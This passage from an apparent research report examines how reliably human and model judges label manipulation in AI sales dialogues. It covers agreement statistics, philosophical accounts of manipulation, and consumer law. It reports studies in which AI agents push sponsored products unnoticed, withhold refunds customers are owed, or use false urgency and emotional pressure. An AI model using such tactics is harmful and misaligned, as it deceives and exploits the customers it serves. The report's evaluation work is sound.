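# How reliably can human and model judges tell persuasion from manipulation in sales dialogues?

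## What are judges asked to decide, and how is their agreement measured?

A sales dialogue is a conversation in which one party, human or AI, tries to get the other to buy something. Retailers now use AI sales agents built on language models like those behind ChatGPT. These agents are meant to persuade, but developers, researchers and regulators want to know whether they also manipulate, that is, whether they get some of their sales through deceit or emotional pressure instead of reasons to buy. To find out, testers collect transcripts of an agent's conversations and have a judge label them. The judge may be a human rater, who reads the dialogue without having taken part in it, or a model judge, a language model instructed to label or score the text. Researchers call the use of a model judge "LLM-as-a-judge". Any claim that an agent manipulates in a given share of its conversations depends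 on these labels.

Customers often don't notice how they were influenced, so simply asking them is not enough. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to push those titles, 61.2% of its users picked one, compared with 22.4% of people who used the search page. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias. Sales figures don't help much either, since well-advised and manipulated customers may both buy.

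Testers also have reason to examine agents that work for a company closely, because the company's interests can conflict with the customer's. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests agents under a similar conflict in customer service rather than sales. The test first checks that an agent knows a customer is owed something, such as a refund, then gives the agent a private business reason to withhold it. A model judge then reads the conversation for false claims. In live sales, labels can be used to decide whether an agent passes an audit. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports an audit of a deployed sales agent, Javo, in which 0.01% of turns contained a prohibited pressure tactic, compared with 0.05% for the comparison agent and a ceiling of 0.1%.

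### Four pitches for a mattress

Suppose a customer tells a mattress seller that she has not slept well since her divorce. The seller could respond in any of these ways.

- **Pitch A.** The seller tells her the sale ends on Sunday, and it does.
- **Pitch B.** The seller uses the same words, and the sale does not end on Sunday.
- **Pitch C.** The seller uses her remark to recommend a model that suits her.
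- **Pitch D.** The seller tells her she has suffered enough and should not let another bad night prove her ex-husband right.

A judge cannot tell pitch A from pitch B using the transcript alone. Pitch B is false urgency, an untrue claim that the customer must act soon, but a judge can know that only by checking the shop's sales calendar. Pitches C and D both use a stated emotion, meaning a feeling or vulnerability the customer has disclosed in the conversation, and checking the calendar won't settle which use is fair. The judge has to decide whether the seller treated the customer's remark as information about what she needs or as a way to push her, and philosophers disagree about what would make the push manipulative.

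### Labels and scores

A judge can give a manipulation label, which is an overall verdict on a dialogue or message, or a tactic label, which records only that a named technique is present. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) collected both for *ChatbotManip*. They had language models write conversations in which a chatbot steers a simulated user towards some outcome, often a purchase. Seven raters, each with a perfect score on a screening test, marked on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that the AI agent "was being manipulative" in each conversation they read. They used the same scale to rate seven tactics: guilt-tripping, peer pressure, negging, reciprocity pressure, gaslighting, emotional blackmail and fear enhancement.

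A tactic label is narrower, but still not easy to apply. *ChatbotManip* defines negging as making the target feel bad about herself and implying that refusal would confirm the feeling while compliance would dispel it. Pitch D fits that definition fairly well, but a rater could also see guilt-tripping in it, or could call it manipulative without finding a tactic on the list that matches. Pitch B doesn't clearly fit any of the seven tactics, because false urgency isn't one of them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), does include false urgency or scarcity among its eight manipulative cues. A count of tactics therefore depends on the codebook, the written definitions and examples that judges use to decide when each label applies.

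How judges classify a claim also depends on the information they are given. Salvi and colleagues gave their judges eleven yes/no codes and the catalogue entry for each book. A claim that the entry contradicts counts as fabrication, while a plausible claim that the entry cannot confirm counts as embellishment. A judge who had the mattress shop's calendar would classify pitch B as a fabrication, but without the calendar, both A and B are only unverifiable.

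Percentages from different tests can differ because the tests label different units. Contro and colleagues label whole conversations, Salvi and colleagues label single product descriptions, and Akbulut and colleagues label single responses. If a seller makes ten responses and one of them is pitch D, a tester may report one manipulative dialogue out of one, or one manipulative response out of ten. Akbulut and colleagues use their labels to measure propensity, which is how often an agent manipulates under stated conditions, rather than whether it can. They found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when they told the model to use such cues, and in 8.8% of responses when they gave it only a hidden goal.

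Some judges give a score on a scale instead. In *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a model judge rates selling skill from 0 to 10, giving credit when, for example, the customer commits to buying in their own words or an objection visibly eases. This scale doesn't measure manipulation, so pitch D may well score highly if it closes the sale. *CogManip* (2026) scores manipulation itself, but its judges used the scale very differently. Some raters' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the model judge's were mostly between 20 and 40. The study therefore rescaled every judge's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them.

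Researchers can also turn a scale into a yes/no label by choosing a cut-off. To train and test detection software, Contro and colleagues averaged the raters' answers and labelled a conversation manipulative if the mean was 4 or higher. They describe 4 as agreement, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it would be the neutral midpoint. When raters are undecided on average, the label could therefore depend on how the scale is numbered.

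### From raw agreement to kappa and AC1

If two judges label the same dialogues, the obvious check on them is raw agreement, the share of dialogues to which they give the same label. Its weakness is that judges can match by luck. Two people who each call nearly everything manipulative will agree most of the time even if neither has read a word. Statisticians have proposed several corrections for this, and most share one form:

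$$\text{score} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score means the judges agree less often than expected by chance. The dispute is over $p_e$, which nobody observes. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that its value follows from a model of how judges would assign labels if they agreed only by chance.

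Cohen's kappa is the usual choice for two raters. It takes each rater's own overall rate of "yes" labels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and asks how often the two would coincide if those labels fell on the dialogues at random:

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For each dialogue, it takes the share of rater pairs who agree, so if two of three raters say yes and one says no, one pair in three agrees. It then averages these shares across dialogues and calculates chance agreement from how often the whole panel used each label. Every dialogue needs the same number of raters.

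Krippendorff's alpha starts from how much the raters disagree. It divides their actual disagreement, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives $1 - D_o/D_e$. Researchers can use alpha when some labels are missing, and on a 7-point scale it can count a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with complete yes/no labels. This is slightly imprecise because alpha pools the two raters' label rates and adjusts for sample size, but the two measures usually give similar values.

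Gwet's AC1 keeps the general form and changes the baseline. With $q$ as the average of the two raters' yes rates,

$$p_e = 2q(1 - q)$$

Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify something, as Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) explain in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. Chance can therefore explain only part of their agreement. For yes/no labels, the agreement expected by chance is never more than one half.

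### The same 80%, two different verdicts

In the example below, two raters label two sets of 100 sales dialogues as manipulative or acceptable. They call about half the dialogues manipulative in the balanced set and nearly all of them manipulative in the skewed set. They disagree on exactly 20 dialogues in each set.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say manipulative | 40 | 78 |
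| Both say acceptable | 40 | 2 |
| Only rater 1 says manipulative | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 says manipulative | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.60** | **0.05** |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.60** | **0.75** |

In the balanced set, each rater uses the label "manipulative" 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 for kappa and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 for AC1, so both scores are 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

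In the skewed set, each rater says "manipulative" 88 times. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.7888, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.7888)/(1 − 0.7888), or about 0.05. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.2112, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.2112)/(1 − 0.2112), or about 0.75. When two raters say "manipulative" at the same rate, the two chance-agreement values add up to one. Both are 0.5 when the labels are evenly split, and they diverge as one label becomes more common.

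The two raters agree four times in five, yet their kappa is only 0.05, a pattern statisticians call the kappa paradox. The low kappa does reflect a real problem. Rater 1 calls 12 of the 100 skewed dialogues acceptable, and rater 2 agrees on 2 of them. If rater 2 had assigned 12 "acceptable" labels at random, about 1.4 would have fallen on rater 1's 12 dialogues. Knowing that one rater found a dialogue acceptable is therefore almost no help in predicting the other's judgment. This is a bad sign for whether these judges can tell persuasion from manipulation, and the AC1 of 0.75 doesn't reflect it.

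*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts Gwet's objection that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the labels, as though raters had assigned every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. Both points seem right, and they concern different questions. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke for the same conclusion, that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than correcting kappa.

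Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, found the same gap between kappa and AC1 in real data from psychiatric interviews. One pair of clinicians saw eight patients, agreed that seven did not have avoidant personality disorder, and disagreed on the eighth. Raw agreement was 88%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.858. The paper recommends AC1 partly because it stays close to raw agreement when a condition is rare. This is weak evidence for AC1, because a chance correction is meant to discount raw agreement.

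A study therefore has to report what share of its dialogues are manipulative. If two judges each classify 90% of manipulative dialogues and 90% of the others correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of any collection. For these same judges, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64 when half the dialogues are manipulative, but when 95% are, kappa falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.76.

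Test sets often contain mostly manipulative dialogues because the testers asked for manipulation. Contro and colleagues report a mix of 80% manipulative, 10% persuasive and 10% helpful conversations. For the general manipulation statement, they report both an alpha of 0.61 and an AC1 of 0.80. Reporting both scores is good practice, but their figures are not fully consistent. Their published annotation counts are closer to 60%, 19% and 20%, so it is unclear which mix the agreement scores are based on. For gaslighting, they report an alpha of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.24. AC1 cannot be that far below alpha when the yes/no labels are complete, so the two scores were probably calculated from the 7-point scale in different ways.

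In live sales the skew is likely to run the other way, with very few turns flagged. At the rate *Selling in the Wild* reports for Javo, a judge who never flagged a turn would match the audit on 99.99% of turns. The same paper reports a kappa of 0.78 between human and model coders over 600 conversations, but this measures agreement on ordinary sales behaviours, such as asking about the customer's needs before recommending anything. It does not show that the coders would agree about pressure. Rare labels can also make agreement impossible to assess. Salvi and colleagues could not evaluate their code for false negative claims because neither human nor model coders found one in the validation sample.

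### Agreement and validity

None of these scores shows that the judges are right. Judges can agree perfectly while their labels lack validity, meaning that the labels fail to capture manipulation itself. If two raters use a codebook that treats every mention of a deadline as manipulative, they will flag both A and B, reach a kappa of 1 over any mixed batch of such pitches, and be wrong about A every time. Raters who assume every deadline is real will be just as consistent and will be wrong about B. James makes the general point that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Two careful people could disagree about pitch D because it is a hard case.

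Judges' labels for claims of fact can be checked against evidence. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the model judge counts a lie only when it can quote the agent's false claim, and human annotators checked its labels using the relevant policy facts. The judge also recorded pressure or urgency, such as deadline and scarcity language. In early validation it disagreed with human labels on about a third of those cases, so the researchers left that field out of their verdict on tactics. Finer statistics would not have solved this problem, because sensitivity and specificity (the shares of manipulative and of acceptable items that a judge labels correctly) can be measured only after someone decides what counts as undue pressure.

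Correlation is even weaker evidence of agreement. *CogManip* reports a correlation of 0.459 between its model judge and its human raters over 1,680 dialogues, with a very small p-value, and calls this strong evidence of consistency. The p-value shows only that the correlation is unlikely to be zero, which is easy to establish with so many dialogues. The square of 0.459 is about 0.21, so the two sets of scores share about a fifth of their variation. Correlation also ignores any constant gap between judges, as James notes, so a judge who scored every pitch 20 points higher than another judge could still correlate perfectly with them.

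### What "moderate" means

Papers often describe agreement scores in words. The most common scheme, from Landis and Koch, labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Other authors used different cut-offs. On the scales that Wongpakaran and colleagues compare, the 0.78 from *Selling in the Wild* is "substantial" for Landis and Koch, "good" for Altman and "excellent" for Fleiss.

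Verbal labels for agreement also don't carry over well from one measure to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the Landis and Koch bands to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. Yet *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee implants, counts 0.80 or more as excellent on both. If the bands are applied to the skewed set, the same two raters show "slight" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. The four counts in the table (78, 2, 10 and 10) are more informative than either label, and a paper can report them in one line.

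## Where does acceptable salesmanship end and manipulation begin?

Judges can label manipulation correctly only if there is some fact about what it is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most place it between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons she can weigh, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Robert Noggle, who defends his own theory of manipulation, surveys the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). He separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Raters tend to answer both at once, because calling a seller manipulative is normally a criticism.

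Definitions of persuasion don't settle where manipulation begins. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion by computers, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition: a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person remains free to choose. The mattress customer can walk out after any of the four pitches, so any pitch that works on her would count as persuasion. The survey also lists the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, including scarcity, the tendency to value something more when it is limited. Pitches A and B use that principle in the same words.

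### Influence the customer doesn't see

One influential view is that manipulators hide what they are doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The target doesn't notice the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion are open, since a customer who hears an argument or a threat knows what is influencing her and can take it into account. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy.

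This view fits the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which most users of the persuading chatbot noticed no bias. It also explains what is wrong with pitch B, where the customer knows that the seller wants a sale but not that he invented the deadline.

However, some manipulation is easy to see. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, cites this case and adds a separate objection. Suppose a car salesperson appeals to a buyer's pride to sell a more expensive model, and the buyer sees through it. The hidden-influence view implies that no manipulation took place. The salesperson would have done the same thing if the buyer had been fooled, so the verdict depends on how alert the buyer was.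 Klenk also worries that the view makes victims look partly at fault and encourages governments to educate customers instead of restraining sellers.

Defenders of the view can reply that open pressure is either persuasion or coercion, not manipulation. If the daughter could have resisted the guilt trip, her father persuaded her with bad reasons, and if she could not, he coerced her. This is consistent, but many people would still call the father manipulative. Defenders could also count any attempt to hide an influence as manipulation, even a failed one. That would cover the car salesperson, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues reject this option because they say a manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware.

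Some philosophers instead treat hidden intentions as the mark of manipulation. Noggle objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a teenager who nags a parent for a phone can be manipulative without hiding what he wants. Most sellers don't hide their aims either. Hidden intentions are a better test when customers mistake a sales agent for a neutral adviser, and Noggle notes that exaggeration probably works best on people who expect objective advice.

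### Influence that gets around reason

Other accounts focus on the customer's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, questions what he takes to be the dominant view, that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. If "bypass" means avoiding reasoning altogether, the clearest examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. None of the four pitches bypasses reasoning in this sense, because each gives the customer something to think about.

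A looser reading that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, because it includes acts that few people would call manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking can move people without telling them anything new, and someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer little evidence of what she is like on other days.

We can avoid this result by accepting that some emotional appeals are rational. But then a judge needs to know which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to resolve. Pitches C and D both appeal to the customer's unhappiness, so a judge can use the definition to separate them only if they already have a view about which appeal is reasonable.

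Massimo Renzo offers a more precise version, which Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Renzo argues that manipulators use the target's reasoning and intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Pitch D fits this account well. The customer may have a good reason to buy a mattress, but the pitch appeals to her wish to prove her ex-husband wrong, which is probably the wrong reason.

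Noggle worries about accounts of this kind because philosophers use "reasons" in several senses. If a person's reasons include whatever she cares about, the customer might have a real reason to mark the end of her marriage with a new bed. Pitch D would then appeal to something that matters to her, although the seller cannot know how much.

According to Klenk, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that an action is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to the target's capacity for reflection. Even an honest deadline might be questionable under that test, because it gives the customer less time to think. A judge would also have to decide how much reflection is sufficient for a given purchase, such as a mattress. Klenk objects that many acceptable influences don't aim at reflection at all.

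### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. For example, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and people should give most attention to whatever matters most for their choice. Deception is then only one kind of manipulation, and judges can also look for a seller who produces misplaced guilt or directs attention to something irrelevant.

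On this account, pitch B is manipulative because it aims to create a false belief. Pitch D moves the customer's attention from her sleep to her former marriage and encourages her to feel that leaving without a mattress would be a defeat. Pitch C keeps her attention on sleep, which is relevant to the purchase.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards to apply. Noggle asks whether the manipulator himself regards the belief or emotion as faulty, while others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether it really is faulty. If head office gives a seller the wrong date and he sincerely tells a customer that the sale ends on Sunday, he has not manipulated her by Noggle's standard, but he may have by the objective one. The same problem arises if an AI agent repeats an out-of-date promotion from its instructions. A judge using Noggle's standard would need to check what the agent knew, as the customer-service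 test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* does.

Trickery doesn't explain every familiar case of manipulation. People who nag, charm or emotionally blackmail someone may not create any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about consent in medicine, describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. The three writers count this pressure as manipulation, though it is weaker than coercion. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

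The customer feels the same pressure in both deadline pitches, whether or not the sale really ends on Sunday, so if pressure makes pitch B manipulative, it makes pitch A manipulative too. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition avoids this problem by treating influence as manipulative when it deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. Pitch B is then manipulative because it is deceptive, and pitch D because the seller presses on something the customer has just said is painful. But the definition doesn't explain what deception and pressure have in common.

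Noggle (2026) tries to answer this question in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* with a theory he also defends in a 2025 book. The theory holds that every manipulator induces a mistake. Trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads her to act against her own better judgment (akrasia).

The claim about pressure is the more doubtful of the two. A customer who buys a pillow to end an awkward conversation may think the relief is worth the price. She has given in to pressure, but it isn't clear that she has acted against her judgment. Noggle could reply that she overestimated how hard it would be to leave, but then her mistake would be a false belief, and the case would no longer show that pressure works through akrasia.

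### Indifference to the customer's reasons

On Klenk's own account, a seller manipulates a customer if he wants her to do, think or feel something and chooses his method without regard to whether it will reveal any reasons she has for it. He may sincerely believe that the mattress is good for her, but he still manipulates her if he chooses his words because they work and doesn't care whether they help her see why she should buy it.

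Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this the "indifference view". He previously described manipulation as careless influence, but people took this to mean that manipulators are lazy. In fact, many plan their methods carefully. He also argues that manipulation doesn't require a human intention. A video recommendation system can manipulate people if its function is to keep them watching and the aim of showing them reasons plays no part in what it recommends.

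Whether manipulation requires intent matters for AI sales agents, whose intentions are hard to establish or may not exist. Noggle describes a similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where an algorithm tries different versions of an interface and keeps the ones that produce more purchases. It might settle on techniques that would be manipulative if a person chose them deliberately. Some philosophers respond that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Another option is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. On Klenk's view, the system itself manipulates customers, even if nobody planned the result.

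The main objection is that the view covers too much. If developers train an agent only to maximise sales, it may be indifferent to the customer's reasons in all four pitches. Even pitch C would be manipulative if the agent recommended a suitable mattress only because suitable recommendations sell well. Klenk accepts this kind of result in an example he takes from Gorin, in which a politician uses sound arguments only because she expects them to win votes. He doesn't regard all manipulation as wrong, and suspects that parents often do nothing wrong when they influence young children in this way. He also acknowledges that it is still a challenge to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. An auditor would have the same problem, since a label that applies to nearly all of an agent's conversations doesn't help the developer find the ones that need fixing.

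Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. This is difficult with a human seller, but testers could try it with a software agent. They could send the same customer messages to a copy of the agent instructed only to help the customer understand her reasons, then compare the replies. If both agents produced pitch C, the sales goal would have made no visible difference to that reply. The copy would be much less likely to produce pitch D.

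### Harm to the customer

Another way to judge a pitch is by whether it leaves the customer worse off. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes a welfarist argument, meaning one based on how well people's lives go. In its account, manipulation replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who are likely to lack important information. The mattress seller, for example, doesn't know what else the customer needs her money for. Barnhill includes a similar idea in her definition of manipulation. She says a manipulated person falls short of the norms for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or in that context probably, not in her self-interest.

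Harm alone is a poor test for individual conversations. Pitch D might sell the customer a mattress she enjoys for ten years, and many people would still object to how the seller used her divorce. Another customer might hear an honest deadline, buy in a hurry and regret it, although nobody manipulated her. Noggle writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target. He compares this to the debate about nudges, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better. In that debate, showing that a nudge benefits people hasn't settled whether it manipulates them.

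A welfarist can reply that pitches like D do harm on average, even if some customers end up happy. That could justify a rule against such pitches, but a judge couldn't use it to determine whether a particular customer was harmed. The rule would also need evidence about what happens to customers after the sale, which transcript labels don't provide.

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a separate kind of wrong. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. On her view, pitch B could be wrong simply because the seller lied. It is harder to say which right pitch D infringes, because the seller neither lied to the customer nor threatened her. The customer may have a right not to have what she said in confidence used against her, but Gibert's critics would want independent reasons to believe that such a right exists.

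### The case for ordinary selling

Some of these accounts make a lot of normal selling look suspicious, but sellers can reasonably reply that customers usually expect them to take the shop's side. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms differ between a shop and a friendship. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that an influence is more manipulative when, among other things, it departs from what people expect. Someone haggling over a rug expects the first price to be inflated but doesn't expect her doctor to exaggerate a diagnosis. Expectations are less settled for an AI agent, which may offer product advice, customer support and a sales pitch in the same chat.

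Emotions can also be relevant to a purchase. People buy mattresses partly because they want to feel better, so a seller who ignored the customer's remark about her sleep would be less helpful. Even her divorce might matter, for example if she now wants a smaller bed. A rule against mentioning stated emotions would prohibit pitch C along with pitch D.

Exaggeration is often harmless because nobody believes it literally. A customer who hears that a mattress gives "the best sleep in the universe" learns only that the seller is enthusiastic. A specific but false claim that it cures back pain is different, since she could easily believe it. Noggle does list exaggeration, charm and nagging among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. Contro and colleagues based their tactics on Noggle's work but chose ones they considered hard to justify in society, and they included none of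 these three.

Philosophers have debated much of this in relation to advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that it very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. Evidence of weak effects is a good answer to claims about harm but a weaker one to objections about method, because a seller can try to manipulate someone and fail. Evidence about advertisements that everyone sees is also of limited use for judging an agent that can adapt its pitch to a customer's personal circumstances, such as a divorce.

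Another defence is that influence is unavoidable, since a seller has to mention something first. Noggle answers a similar argument about nudges with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

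Human raters may consider more sales tactics manipulative than defenders of ordinary selling would. When Contro and colleagues asked chatbots only to be persuasive, annotators judged 75% of the conversations manipulative, compared with 10% when the chatbots were asked to be helpful. These percentages don't show whether the chatbots went beyond ordinary selling or the annotators objected to a chatbot taking sides at all. They also aren't specific to sales, because only 26% of the reviews in the dataset concern consumer advice.

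### Where the law draws lines

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined precisely. Felicia Ackerman argues that features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses all count towards manipulation, but none of them is necessary or sufficient. Sunstein thinks lawmakers can manage with an approximate definition, as long as it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. Existing consumer law works roughly this way, and it is clearer about false urgency than about emotional pressure.

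The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Item 7 of Annex I covers falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available for only a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time or opportunity for an informed choice. This covers pitch B but not pitch A, because the claim has to be false. If the shop ended its sale on Sunday and started an identical one on Monday, the seller's words could be accurate and still give the false impression that the price would soon be unavailable. Article 5 allows ordinary advertising exaggeration that people are not supposed to take literally.

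Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs, or is likely to impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice. It must also lead the consumer to a decision he would not otherwise have made, or be likely to. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

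Article 9 lists factors that courts and regulators should consider, including whether the trader knowingly exploits a specific misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. In pitch D, the seller knows about the divorce and uses it to influence the purchase. A court would still have to decide whether the divorce was serious enough to impair the customer's judgment, and whether the seller had any power over her when she could leave. Pitch C uses the same information to make a suitable recommendation, which is unlikely to impair her freedom of choice.

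Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so one unwanted mattress purchase would probably not be enough. The bans cover distortion that is either the objective or the effect of the practice, which may make them easier to apply to an agent whose developer did not plan the behaviour.

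In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. The Commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and doesn't have to prove intent. Under its pricing guides, sellers should not call an offer limited when it isn't. A 2022 report by the Commission's staff lists fake countdown timers and false low-stock messages among dark patterns, which are designs that trick or steer users. The Commission generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration.

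Pitch B would therefore be deceptive, but pitch D makes no false factual claim. The Commission would probably have to show that pitch D was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The seller could argue that the customer was free to leave.

### Verdicts on the four pitches

None of these philosophers discusses the mattress shop, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions, made on the assumption that the recommendation in pitch C suits the customer.

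| Is it manipulative or unlawful? | A: true deadline | B: false deadline | C: suitable recommendation | D: appeal to the divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden influence** | No | Yes, if she doesn't realise the deadline is false | No | Only if she doesn't see how the seller is pushing her |
| **Subverting reason** | No | Yes, if intentional | No | Probably |
| **Trickery** | No | Yes, if the seller knows it is false | No | Yes, if the seller regards the emotion as misplaced |
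| **Pressure or playing on weakness** | Probably not | The pressure is the same as in A | No | Yes |
| **Indifference** | Depends why the seller chose it | Yes, if he knows it is false | Depends why the seller chose it | Very likely |
| **Harm** | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the outcome |
| **EU unfair practices rules** | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful | Depends on how far it impairs her judgment |
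| **EU AI Act, if the seller is an AI** | Lawful | Only with significant harm | Lawful | Only with significant harm |
| **US consumer law** | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful | Depends on the injury |

The strongest agreement is about pitch B, if the seller knows the deadline is false. This agreement helps only a judge who has the shop's sales calendar. The calendar can show that the deadline is false, but not whether the seller lied or made a mistake. That difference matters for Noggle's early account, but the US deception rule can apply in either case.

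Pitch C is acceptable on most accounts, although a transcript may not show whether the recommendation is suitable. The seller might recommend the most expensive mattress and describe it as ideal for people who sleep badly. To check that claim, a judge would need to compare the mattress with the others in the shop.

Pitch D would probably count as manipulative under most of the philosophical accounts, but for different reasons. One rater may object that the divorce is irrelevant to the purchase, and another that the seller is exploiting a weakness. They would give the same label but disagree about what manipulation is. A third rater might interpret the words the same way and call the pitch acceptable because the customer can see what the seller is doing. A codebook can require all three to apply the same account, but whoever writes it still has to choose that account.

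Testers can get some of the missing information more easily for an AI agent than for a human seller. They can read the agent's instructions, find out whether developers trained it to maximise sales, and check its claims against the shop's records. None of this would show whether the customer noticed the pressure or later regretted the purchase.

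## How often do human judges agree that a conversation is manipulative?

Two raters can hold different theories of manipulation and still give pitch D the same label, so how often their labels differ in practice has to be measured. Several research groups have done this by giving the same conversations to more than one rater. When they ask only whether a conversation is manipulative, kappa and alpha fall between about 0.4 and 0.7, and two raters give the same answer roughly 70% to 87% of the time. Few of the conversations involve selling, and none took place between a real seller and a real customer.

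### Films, a reality show and courtrooms

The usual reference point is *MentalManip*, a set of dialogues that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew from 617 film scripts. Manipulation is rare in most dialogue, so they searched for likely examples using a text classifier and 175 phrases that manipulators often use. To train the classifier, they checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and agreed with it on only 464. The search left 4,876 dialogues. Seventeen students attended tutorials, and then three of them read each dialogue and judged whether it contained "elements of mental manipulation".

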